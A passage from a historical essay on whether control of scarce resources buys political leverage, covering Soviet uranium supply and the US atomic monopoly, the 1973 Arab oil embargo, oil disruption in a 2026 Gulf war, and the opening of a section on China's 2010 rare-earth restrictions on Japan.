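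Share of world output was also a poor measure of what the Soviet Union lacked, because a first bomb takes a fixed and fairly small amount of uranium. Shamberg, in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), reports that the uranium from the first Soviet production reactor contained only 0.01 per cent plutonium. At that rate, the roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium in an early bomb required about 60 tons of uranium, plus whatever else was needed to keep the reactor running. Groves assumed that a project needed a working stock of about 100 tons. A rival could obtain that much with only a tiny share of the world's supply. Controlling ore could therefore limit the number of Soviet bombs much more easily than it could prevent the first one.

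### Where the Soviet Union got its uranium

The shortage hurt the Soviet project from the start. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, needed about 50 tons of pure uranium for his first experimental reactor. The country had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), and its known deposits in Central Asia were poor and scattered. In April 1945 only 565 people worked at the uranium mines there, and donkeys and camels carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains.

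The first large Soviet supply of uranium came from Germany. In March 1945 the Soviet government decided to send teams of scientists there in secret police uniforms. They numbered close to 40, according to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), when the only Soviet atomic laboratory had a staff of fewer than 100. After Germany's defeat, they found about 100 tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium, a country whose ore the Trust was trying to buy up. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year in building the reactor, which he started on 25 December 1946 with 45 tons of uranium.

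The Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote his letter, the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman notes in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the treaty resembled the Belgian agreement of 1944, and suggests that Soviet officials may have copied it, since their spies knew about the original. By 1948 nearly half of the 7,966 workers were German prisoners of war, and Czechoslovak convicts joined them the next year.

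A much richer source lay just across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves mentions neither Saxony nor Czechoslovakia in his letter. The Saxon mines produced only 17 tons of uranium in 1946, but by 1950 or 1951 they had about 200,000 employees, according to the company history of Wismut, which ran them. The table gives Shamberg's figures for uranium production in tons, where "Eastern Europe" means East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland.

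| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Eastern Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

From 1947 to 1949 the Central Asian mines produced about 400 tons. With the Eastern European ore, the Soviet Union passed 400 tons by early 1948, almost two years sooner. This comparison is only a rough measure of how much the foreign ore helped, because Stalin could have sent more workers to Central Asia if necessary. But the main substitute for the Congo's uranium came from land that the Red Army had just occupied, and the price formula for lost imports does not account for a buyer that can gain suppliers by conquest.

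### Why the forecasts were wrong

In September 1945, Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union might take about ten years to build an atomic bomb. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need between 5 and 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. President Harry Truman thought they would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

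Several physicists predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves did. Leo Szilard suggested in 1945 that it would take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz suggested five in 1946. Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to give later dates. Unlike most physicists, Groves knew about the Trust's hold on uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet industry and engineers, while the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them.

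The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb did not improve with time. In October 1946 its analysts first estimated that the Soviet Union would produce one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet programme was larger than they believed. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its compounds, and nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

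However, the analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, and their estimates of Soviet ore were too low to support production on this scale. They thought the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. In June 1947 they concluded that such reserves could not supply the two large reactors that the calcium figure implied, and that uranium production must be going badly. By the end of 1950 mines under Soviet control had produced almost 4,000 tons. The calcium figure was too high for 1947, when the mines delivered about 275 tons, but it correctly indicated that the programme was moving towards large-scale production.

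The same report included a worst case that turned out to be nearly correct. The analysts supposed that the Soviets had just started a small reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and would then move at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. Kurchatov's reactor had already been running for just over five months when the report was written. The Soviet project took 32 months to get from that reactor to a bomb test, and the Americans had taken about 31. The analysts' method was sound, but they treated the date it gave as unlikely because they trusted the ore surveys.

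### How much ore, espionage and Soviet industry mattered

Espionage saved the Soviet project perhaps two or three years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied a sketch of the American bomb and explained how to set off plutonium by compressing it with ordinary explosives. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without stolen information, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Soviet physicists were good enough to check and use what the spies sent. But the spies could not supply uranium, and the government ignored some of their early reports. Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money.

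German specialists also helped, especially with uranium metal production and enrichment. Oleynikov concludes that they sped up the work but the Soviets could have built a bomb without them.

The largest cause was probably the amount of labour Stalin could command. After Hiroshima he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the main plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the whole project in 1951, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war. Groves had reasonably judged that such a damaged economy could not support a nuclear industry in normal circumstances. Gordin argues that circumstances under Stalin were not normal, because he could sacrifice civilian needs without fear of unrest.

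The shortage of ore slowed the project, and Gordin counts it among the main obstacles. About half of the 600,000 people were prospecting for uranium or mining it, which gives some idea of how much labor the shortage required. We don't know how many months of delay the Trust itself caused, because the Soviet mines would have been poor and undeveloped even if Groves had never bought anything, and we don't know how much ore the Congo or another producer would have sold to Stalin. If they would have sold him very little, the Trust's purchases made only a small difference.

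### Did the bomb win concessions in 1945?

The historian Gar Alperovitz made the best-known case that the bomb changed Soviet behaviour, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). He argued that the United States did not need the bomb to defeat Japan, and that American leaders used it partly to strengthen their position against the Soviet Union. According to Gill's summary of his argument in *Cold War Origins*, American diplomacy became firmer after Hiroshima, and the Soviets at first became more willing to yield. In August 1945, for example, they accepted the postponement of a Bulgarian election that the Americans considered unfair.

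The concessions soon stopped. In September the foreign ministers met in London, and James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, pressed for changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and refused, and the meeting failed. In December Byrnes settled for a promise that each government would add two ministers from other parties, which left the communists in control.

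The pressure may have made Stalin less flexible. According to Holloway, Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb as a threat and decided that giving way would only encourage them, so his negotiators took a hard line and pretended not to care about the bomb. Holloway also finds that the American government never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. It made no explicit threat that the Soviets could have tested or obeyed.

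Even if Alperovitz's reading of August 1945 is right, the United States gained little. The Soviet Union delayed one election in Bulgaria by a few months and kept its control over the country. The Soviets also had another reason to postpone the election, because they still wanted Western recognition for the Bulgarian government.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to exchange its monopoly for a permanent system of control. In November 1945 it joined Britain and Canada in offering to share basic scientific knowledge with any country that would do the same. They would not share the details of industrial production until there were safeguards against their use in weapons (text in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive).

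The U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. According to the report, inspectors alone would struggle to catch a government that ran its own mines and reactors. If only the Authority could legally run them, any national mine would be evidence of cheating. The plan would have turned the Trust's attempt to control all uranium into an international monopoly.

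Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that countries that broke the rules should be punished, and that no Security Council member could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss enforcement. Soviet leaders believed the Baruch Plan required them to open their territory and stop their own project while the Americans kept their bombs. The American government thought the Soviet proposal would make it give up its bombs in exchange for an unverified promise. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none,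 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even on a different timetable. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs earlier, because his worry was the American monopoly. The plan was the United States' most ambitious attempt to gain something from that monopoly, and it failed.

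### The Berlin blockade and the calls for preventive war

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western part of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. Stalin wanted the three governments to drop their plans for a separate West German state or leave the city. They supplied West Berlin by air until he lifted the blockade in May 1949, and founded the West German state the same month.

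The American monopoly had not stopped Stalin from blockading Berlin. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs without modification. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the historian John Lewis Gaddis counts the move as a success because the Soviets never shot down the planes supplying the city. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, replies that this redefines the purpose of the threat after the fact, since the blockade continued for another ten months.

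Vasquez and Owsiak, in *The Berlin Crises* (2025), conclude that atomic weapons played no obvious part in starting or ending the crisis, and that it stayed short of war largely because neither leader wanted one so soon. The bomb may still have made Stalin more careful about shooting at aircraft. That would be deterrence, which discourages an action the other side has not yet taken, and it would not show that the bomb could make him give something up.

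Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) tested this distinction on more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another country's behaviour. Nuclear-armed countries were no more likely than others to succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such threats work best when the threatening country could seize the thing in dispute, or could punish its opponent with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. Destroying Sofia with an atomic bomb in 1945 would not have installed a different Bulgarian government. The result is an average over many decades, and one country had the bomb while its main rival did not for only a few of those years.

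Another reason the monopoly had little effect is that the United States had very few bombs. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in 1948. Fuchs gave Soviet leaders enough information to know that the stock was small, and they had just survived a German invasion that destroyed far more than a dozen atomic bombs could.

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Several American officers and officials called for a preventive attack, especially after the Soviet test.

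Truman's government decided against preventive war partly because it doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe, which the United States had few troops left to defend. The policy paper NSC-68 repeated this objection in April 1950 and added a moral one, that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September.

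### Britain and the end of scarce uranium

The United States also cut off Britain, which had helped it build the bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill had promised a "full and effective interchange" of scientific information, with separate arrangements for the design of large plants. In August 1946 Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials with any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret promise to Britain.

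Britain still had some leverage through the ore. During the war the Trust had sent its uranium to American weapons plants, and minutes published by the U.S. State Department record a British warning that this left Britain with no reserve. After the war Britain began to claim half of the Congo's output, just as the Americans wanted more of it for bombs. In January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949, and gave up its right under the Quebec Agreement to be asked before the Americans used the bomb. In return it got technical information on subjects that included reactors fuelled with natural uranium, but nothing on how to design a weapon.

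The British government had already decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and it tested one off the coast of Australia nearly six years later, on 3 October 1952. Britain had access to Congo ore and to scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union had taken after Hiroshima with much poorer ore of its own. This suggests that money and labour mattered more than access to good uranium, although Britain also lacked the kind of help Fuchs had given the Soviets.

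For a few more years the United States and Britain could use uranium supplies to hinder weaker nuclear programmes. In 1950 France was about to supply uranium to Norway, which would have given the French access to Norwegian heavy water, which is used in some reactors. American officials persuaded Britain to offer Norway some Dutch uranium, and France lost the deal.

By then geologists were finding uranium in many more kinds of rock than they had expected. In 1952 South Africa opened the first plant to extract it by ion exchange, a chemical process that made poor ores worth mining. Adamson dates the change in American policy to December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international stock of nuclear material for peaceful uses. The United States gave up trying to own the world's ore and went on to sell enriched uranium to countries that accepted its conditions.

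## The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and what oil power achieved afterwards

In October 1973 a group of Arab governments withheld oil to make other countries change their policies towards Israel. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October to win back land it had captured in 1967, and the United States was flying weapons to Israel. Libya had threatened oil companies in 1970 to get more money, but the 1973 embargo was meant to win political concessions from other states, so it is a much better test of whether oil works as a means of coercion.

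### Price rises, production cuts and the embargo

Within a few weeks, oil exporters raised prices, cut production and refused to sell to certain countries. OPEC only raised the price, though many accounts call all three measures a single "OPEC embargo". On 16 October six Persian Gulf members of OPEC, including Iran, raised the posted price of Saudi light crude from $3.01 to $5.12 a barrel. In December they raised it to $11.65, starting on 1 January 1974. Their reasons were economic. According to Phenomenal World (2023), they needed money for ambitious development projects, the dollar had lost value, and they thought consumers were using up the exporters' reserves too fast.

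The production cuts came from a different group, the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries (OAPEC), to which Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela did not belong. Iraq was a member but did not take part in the cuts. On 17 October OAPEC's oil ministers agreed to cut output by 5 per cent at once and by another 5 per cent each month until Israel withdrew. In early November they raised the cut to 25 per cent of September's output.

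Arab ministers recommended an embargo on 17 October. Libya stopped oil exports to the United States on 19 October, the day President Richard Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid to Israel, and the other Arab exporters followed the next day, according to the Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973*. The embargo also covered the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia.

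In November 1973 the Arab members of OPEC produced 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a loss of 7.5 per cent of world output, according to the economist James Hamilton's *Historical Oil Shocks* (2011). Iran and other producers replaced only a small part of this loss.

A 7.5 per cent loss of oil supply can multiply the price because drivers and factories can't quickly use less oil. If a 10 per cent price rise reduces oil use by about 0.6 per cent in the first few months, the price must reach about 3.7 times its old level to cut use by 7.5 per cent. If buyers have several years to replace their cars and boilers, and the same 10 per cent rise reduces use by about 2.8 per cent, a price rise of about 30 per cent is enough.

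According to the Cato Institute, panic buying after the embargo also caused a jump in spot prices, which buyers pay for single cargoes at short notice. At an Iranian auction in December, some buyers bid more than $17 a barrel. The Arab cuts therefore helped OPEC charge more, although the Arab producers and OPEC had different aims.

### Why the embargo could not single out a country

A refinery that loses Saudi oil can usually run on similar oil from somewhere else. Suppose a company ships 100 cargoes a year from Saudi Arabia to Rotterdam and 100 from Iran to Hamburg. If Saudi Arabia refuses to supply Rotterdam, the company can swap the destinations, and both ports still receive 100 cargoes. If Saudi Arabia also cuts its exports to 80 cargoes, the company has only 180 to deliver. It can send 90 to each port, so Hamburg loses as much as Rotterdam.

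The large oil companies did much the same in 1973. They were losing their Middle Eastern concessions, but they still controlled most of the tankers. The Arab governments had classed Britain as a friendly country, which in theory could buy all the Arab oil it wanted. The prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP and Shell to supply Britain in full, and both refused, although the British government owned about half of BP. Licklider (1988) reports in *The Power of Oil* that the Netherlands, which was under embargo, lost no more of its oil than its neighbours did.

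The United States was the embargo's main target but one of the countries least exposed to it. In 1972 Arab oil made up 17.9 per cent of American oil imports but only 6.1 per cent of the country's total supply, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Energy As Weapon*. Americans still queued for petrol, partly because price controls and government allocation rules kept fuel from reaching the places that were short of it.

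Only the production cut caused a shortage that companies could not fix by redirecting ships, but it also hurt countries that the Arab governments wanted to keep as friends. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* counts this harm to friendly countries in Europe, Africa, Latin America and Asia among the main problems with using oil for political ends.

### What the Arab governments demanded and obtained

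The Arab governments wanted Israel to return the land it had captured in 1967, grant the "legitimate rights" of the Palestinians, and accept a change in the status of Jerusalem. They expected the industrial countries to press Israel directly or through the United States, the only government with much influence over Israel.

The European Community's members met to discuss a Dutch request to share oil, but on 6 November they issued a statement on the Middle East instead. It called on Israel to end "the territorial occupation", without specifying whether that meant all the land or only some, and mentioned Palestinian rights without listing them. The Arab governments then exempted every member from the next 5 per cent cut except the Netherlands, which had also signed the statement. The other members refused to share their oil with the Dutch until the shortage had begun to ease, and they agreed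 then partly because the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

Japan imported nearly all its oil, which supplied about 70 per cent of its energy. It issued a statement much like the European one, but the Saudi and Kuwaiti governments declared Japan unfriendly the next day. Japan tried again on 22 November, when it called for Israel to leave all the land captured in 1967, supported Palestinian self-determination, and warned that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. It also promised Middle Eastern countries up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it apparently never paid.

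The Arab governments had reportedly asked Japan to break off diplomatic relations with Israel, end all trade with it, give the Arab side military help, and press the United States to change its policy. Japan did not break relations, end trade or send weapons. It did try to press the United States, but Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, seems to have thought little of its attempts. The Arab governments still classed Japan as friendly on 25 December.

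Licklider tested whether the oil weapon had changed policy by tracing how five countries dealt with the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, using published material and interviews with officials. He chose the United States; the embargoed Netherlands; "friendly" Britain; Japan, the industrial country most dependent on Middle Eastern oil; and Canada, the least dependent. Whenever he found a change, he looked for other explanations.

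He judged the immediate effect on policy "small or negligible". The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, before the war. Japan had voted for Palestinian rights at the United Nations in 1970. Canada abstained on a UN resolution that it had opposed a year earlier, but it moved so quickly and quietly that it had probably already decided. Britain kept its existing policy.

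European governments also refused to let the United States use their bases to resupply Israel. Licklider considers this the only short-term change that may have been more than rhetoric. The refusal had a limited effect because Portugal let American planes refuel in the Azores, which helps explain why Arab states embargoed Portugal.

Licklider ranks the possible responses on a five-step scale, from verbal disagreement with Israel to military force against it. The formal Arab demands fell on the top two steps because they required other countries to force Israel to give way. The Arab governments mostly obtained responses at the bottom of the scale. No country in the study cut its trade with Israel or withdrew recognition.

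European and Japanese governments became more sympathetic to the Palestinians over the next few years. In June 1980 the European Community supported Palestinian self-determination and wanted the Palestine Liberation Organization to take part in peace talks. But almost none of the Dutch, Canadian and American officials interviewed for the study mentioned fear of another cut-off as a reason. A more likely reason is that higher oil prices had made Arab states rich and therefore important customers for Western exports. Most sanctions cost the country that imposes them money, so other suppliers can't count on gaining influence this way.

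### American diplomacy and the end of the embargo

The best evidence that the embargo worked is the change in American diplomacy. Before the war the United States had put little pressure on Israel to negotiate. Afterwards Kissinger spent months flying between Middle Eastern capitals, and on 18 January 1974 Egypt and Israel signed an agreement under which Israeli troops withdrew from the Suez Canal. Arab governments had linked the end of the embargo to progress of this kind. On 18 March most of them lifted it for the United States, while Kissinger was still working on a similar agreement between Israel and Syria, which followed in May. The embargo on the Netherlands lasted until July.

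Several observers at the time concluded that oil had changed Western diplomacy. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that the cuts had an enormous effect on Western Europe and influenced the United States more than ever before. The political scientist Klaus Knorr later counted the episode as one of only four examples of successful economic coercion, although he doubted that the embargo itself had contributed much.

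However, Licklider thinks that American policy would have been much the same without the embargo. He points out that the United States was already arranging a ceasefire when the embargo began, and that its policy since 1967 had been that Israel should trade captured land for peace. Kissinger worried more about a confrontation with the Soviet Union than about oil, and he kept the agencies responsible for oil out of the negotiations. The war had also given Egypt and Israel reasons to negotiate.

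The Arab governments also reduced their demands. In October they wanted Israel to withdraw completely. On 9 December they said they would accept a timetable for withdrawal, guaranteed by the United States. In March they lifted the embargo without getting the timetable. Oil may have made Kissinger's work more urgent, but Israel gave up only a strip of land near the Suez Canal, and the agreement did not cover the Palestinians or Jerusalem.

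In *Making Use of the "Oil Weapon"* (2012), the historian Rüdiger Graf objects to judging the embargo as a success or a failure. He sees it as a form of communication in which both sides kept redefining what the measures were for, and many people in Arab and Western countries used them for their own purposes. For example, an Arab ruler could use an embargo to satisfy public opinion at home even if no Western government changed its mind. This is a good reason not to treat the official demands as the only aim, but it does not show that the embargo obtained them.

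### Why so much pressure produced so little change

The oil weapon did a lot of economic damage but did not get leaders to change their policies, even though oil had looked ideal for coercion. Industrial economies depended on oil, could not replace it quickly, and used so much that large stockpiles were hard to build. The governments under pressure also had less at stake in the Arab-Israeli conflict than Israel did.

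No prominent politician in the five countries seems to have changed position on the Arab-Israeli conflict. Business groups asked for policies friendlier to the Arab side, but had little influence. No significant party blamed its government for bringing on the crisis, even in the Netherlands, where at least seven parties sat in parliament. Opinion polls in the United States, Britain and Canada showed little change in attitudes towards Israel. A public threat can also make it harder for politicians to give in, because it turns an argument about Israel into one about whether a country lets foreigners dictate its policy.

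The pressure was also brief, as the governments believed they were in serious danger for about six weeks to two months. Supplies began to improve in late November, and on 25 December the Arab producers cancelled the next cut and started to restore output. A government that expected the shortage to pass had little reason to make a lasting concession.

### How importers reduced their dependence

In November 1974 sixteen industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to deal with future shortages. Members agreed to hold emergency stocks equal to 60 days of net oil imports, and later raised this to 90 days. They also promised to share oil if supply fell by 7 per cent or more, so a supplier could no longer expect them to abandon one another the way the Europeans had at first abandoned the Dutch. The United States began its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975.

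On 7 November 1973, Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. Instead, American oil imports were about 40 per cent higher in 1977 than in 1973.

New oil took years to arrive. Companies had already found the large fields in Alaska and the North Sea between 1968 and 1970. Lawsuits delayed a pipeline across Alaska until Congress approved it in November 1973, and oil began to flow through it in 1977. British North Sea production started in 1975. By 1985 Alaska and the North Sea together produced over 5 million barrels a day, more than the Arab producers had withheld in November 1973.

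Consumers also learned to use less oil. American measures included a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour and fuel economy standards, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo* describes. The standards required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the 1974 average. Power companies replaced oil with coal and nuclear energy. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, oil prices more than doubled again, to over $30 a barrel, and world oil consumption fell by about 10 per cent between 1979 and 1983.

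High prices would have caused much of this even without an embargo. But fear of another cut-off led governments to pay for alternatives that were not yet profitable. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies expects the same after any future use of the oil weapon. It expects exporters to earn more at first, then lose revenue as importers cut their dependence, whatever the cost.

### The price collapse of 1986

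In 1973 OPEC's members produced about 30 million barrels a day, more than half of the world's oil. By 1985 they produced about 16 million, or less than a third. They had tried to keep the price high while other producers expanded and demand fell, so they had to sell less and less.

Saudi Arabia made most of OPEC's production cuts. The group introduced quotas in 1982, but many members exceeded them, and Saudi Arabia reduced its own output to compensate. Its production fell from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985, and its oil revenue fell from $119 billion to $26 billion.

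In the second half of 1985 the Saudi government stopped defending the oil price and set out to win back customers. It offered refiners "netback" contracts, in which the price of crude oil depended on what the refined products later sold for. If a refiner sells the petrol and diesel from one barrel for $25, and the contract allows $3 for refining, transport and profit, the refiner pays Saudi Arabia $22. If the products fetch only $15, it pays $12 and still keeps $3. Refiners could no longer lose money when prices fell, so they bought as much as they could, and the market filled with oil.

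The American benchmark oil price fell from over $30 a barrel in November 1985 to about $10 in mid-1986. OPEC's share of world output then recovered to a little under 40 per cent in 1990, but it did not return to its 1973 level. Substitutes took about twelve years to bring down OPEC's price. The exporters earned enormous sums during that time, so oil gave them far more power to raise money than to change other countries' foreign policies.

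### How far OPEC acts as a cartel

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to produce less so that they can charge more. It has to set limits low enough to make its members cut production, and it has to enforce them, because each member gains by secretly selling extra while the others hold back. The political scientist Jeff Colgan argues in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC neither sets such limits nor makes its members obey the ones it has.

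Colgan compared OPEC members' oil production with their quotas and with what he would expect them to produce if they did not belong. He found that membership had little or no effect on production, and that countries did not noticeably restrain their output after joining. Between 1982 and 2009, the members as a group exceeded their quotas 96 per cent of the time. He calls the cartel a "rational myth", which members have reason to keep alive because it brings them prestige. In his data, OPEC membership was associated with more foreign embassies and other diplomatic missions.

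Economists who see OPEC as a cartel point out that its members hold most of the world's cheap oil but produce well under half of all oil. In a competitive market, the cheapest oil would usually be sold first. But a government might also produce slowly for its own reasons, such as saving oil for later generations, so slow production does not prove that OPEC's agreements work.

A better reply to Colgan is that Saudi Arabia has real power even if OPEC does not. For decades it has kept spare capacity, wells and equipment it can bring into use within weeks. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an international embargo and the war removed more than 4 million barrels a day from the market. Saudi Arabia raised its output by about 3 million barrels a day by the end of the year. Pierru, Smith and Zamrik, in *OPEC's Impact on Oil Price Volatility* (2018), estimate that the use of spare capacity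 has reduced swings in the oil price, perhaps by as much as half.

This capacity lets Saudi Arabia punish competitors, as it did in 1986, and makes other governments want its help in a crisis. It can also help the kingdom resist pressure. In October 2022 Saudi Arabia and its partners lowered their production targets by 2 million barrels a day despite strong American objections. In these cases Saudi Arabia influenced prices or refused requests, but none of them shows it forcing a large country to reverse an important policy.

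### Oil supply in the 2026 Gulf war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has caused the largest disruption in the history of the oil market. It nearly stopped traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. In 2025 about 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and by 11 March exports had fallen below 10 per cent of their pre-war level, according to the IEA (2026). Gulf producers had to shut wells because they couldn't ship the oil, so Iran could keep its neighbours' oil off the market without owning it. By May these producers had cut output by more than 14 million barrels a day, according to Zawya's *Global oil supply to plunge below demand this year on Iran war* (2026).

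IEA members agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, more than in any of the five earlier releases. The release equals 20 days of the strait's normal traffic, and their full reserves, about 1.8 billion barrels including stocks that companies must hold, equal about 90 days.

From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The loss, roughly 7.5 per cent of supply, was about the same share as in November 1973 and lasted much longer. But the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at about $115 a barrel, some 60 per cent above its pre-war level, whereas OPEC's posted price almost quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

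Several things probably kept the price down. Before the war, the IEA had expected a surplus of nearly 4 million barrels a day for 2026. Buyers drew on stocks, which fell by 410 million barrels from the end of February to the end of July, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). Demand in the second quarter was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. China, the largest importer of crude, cut its purchases sharply.

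Saudi spare capacity was of little use because most of it was on the wrong side of the strait. In July Saudi Arabia could have produced 12.11 million barrels a day but produced 8.24 million. The IEA put the usable spare capacity of all OPEC members at 0.07 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates, one of the few other members with much spare capacity, had left OPEC on 1 May, according to Energy Connects' *IEA and OPEC* (2026).

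The closure did give Iran something to bargain with. In June it agreed with the United States to reopen the strait and restart talks on its nuclear programme, according to World Oil's *U.S., Iran strike deal to reopen Strait of Hormuz, sending oil lower* (2026). By early July Brent had fallen to about $71 a barrel, its lowest price since before the war. Fighting then resumed, the strait effectively closed again, and the price rose as high as $105. We can't tell how much the June agreement was due to the oil shortage rather than to the war's other harms.

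Since then exports have recovered without a settlement. Some tankers cross the strait at night with their tracking signals off, then transfer their oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman. Some oil leaves by pipeline. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) reported that OPEC and its partners produced 97 per cent as much crude in October as in February, and that the IEA expected a world surplus in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump said on 1 December that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran. If he meant it, Iran's hold over the strait gave it less leverage in December than in June.

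Iran can still do damage. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reported that tankers struck mines in the strait at the start of December. Brent traded at about $93 on 4 December, roughly 30 per cent above its pre-war price. Importers also have smaller stocks to draw on if the strait closes again.

If the danger to shipping continues, importers may stop needing most of the oil that passes through the Strait of Hormuz. In one IEA scenario, which the agency does not present as a forecast, the amount the world needs from the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Importers would then have escaped their dependence on the strait in about nine years, somewhat less time than they took to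 bring down OPEC's price after 1973.

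## China's rare-earth restrictions on Japan in 2010

In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, Japanese companies reported that their rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. At the time, China produced about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, and no other country could quickly replace that supply. This seemed to put it in a much stronger position than the Arab oil producers of 1973, who withheld about 7.5 per cent of the world's oil. Writers on trade and security often cite the episode as a warning about relying on one supplier, but they still disagree about whether China imposed an embargo at all.

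### What rare earths are and why China came to supply them

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most manufacturers need only small amounts. Neodymium is used in the strong magnets in electric motors and wind turbines, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working when they get hot. Glassmakers use cerium for polishing. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are much scarcer than light ones such as cerium.

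Most rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) puts China's share of known reserves at only about 30 per cent. In the 1980s the United States was the main producer, mostly from the Mountain Pass mine in California. According to the Hudson Institute's *Beware China's control of rare earth minerals*, China overtook it through cheap loans to state mines, cheap labour and weak environmental rules, which helped raise Chinese output by 40 per cent a year from 1978 to 1989. The ore often contains thorium, the radioactive metal that the Combined Development Trust had bought alongside uranium. Knowledge at Wharton cites the thorium as a reason other countries were reluctant to mine more. Mountain Pass stopped production in 2002.

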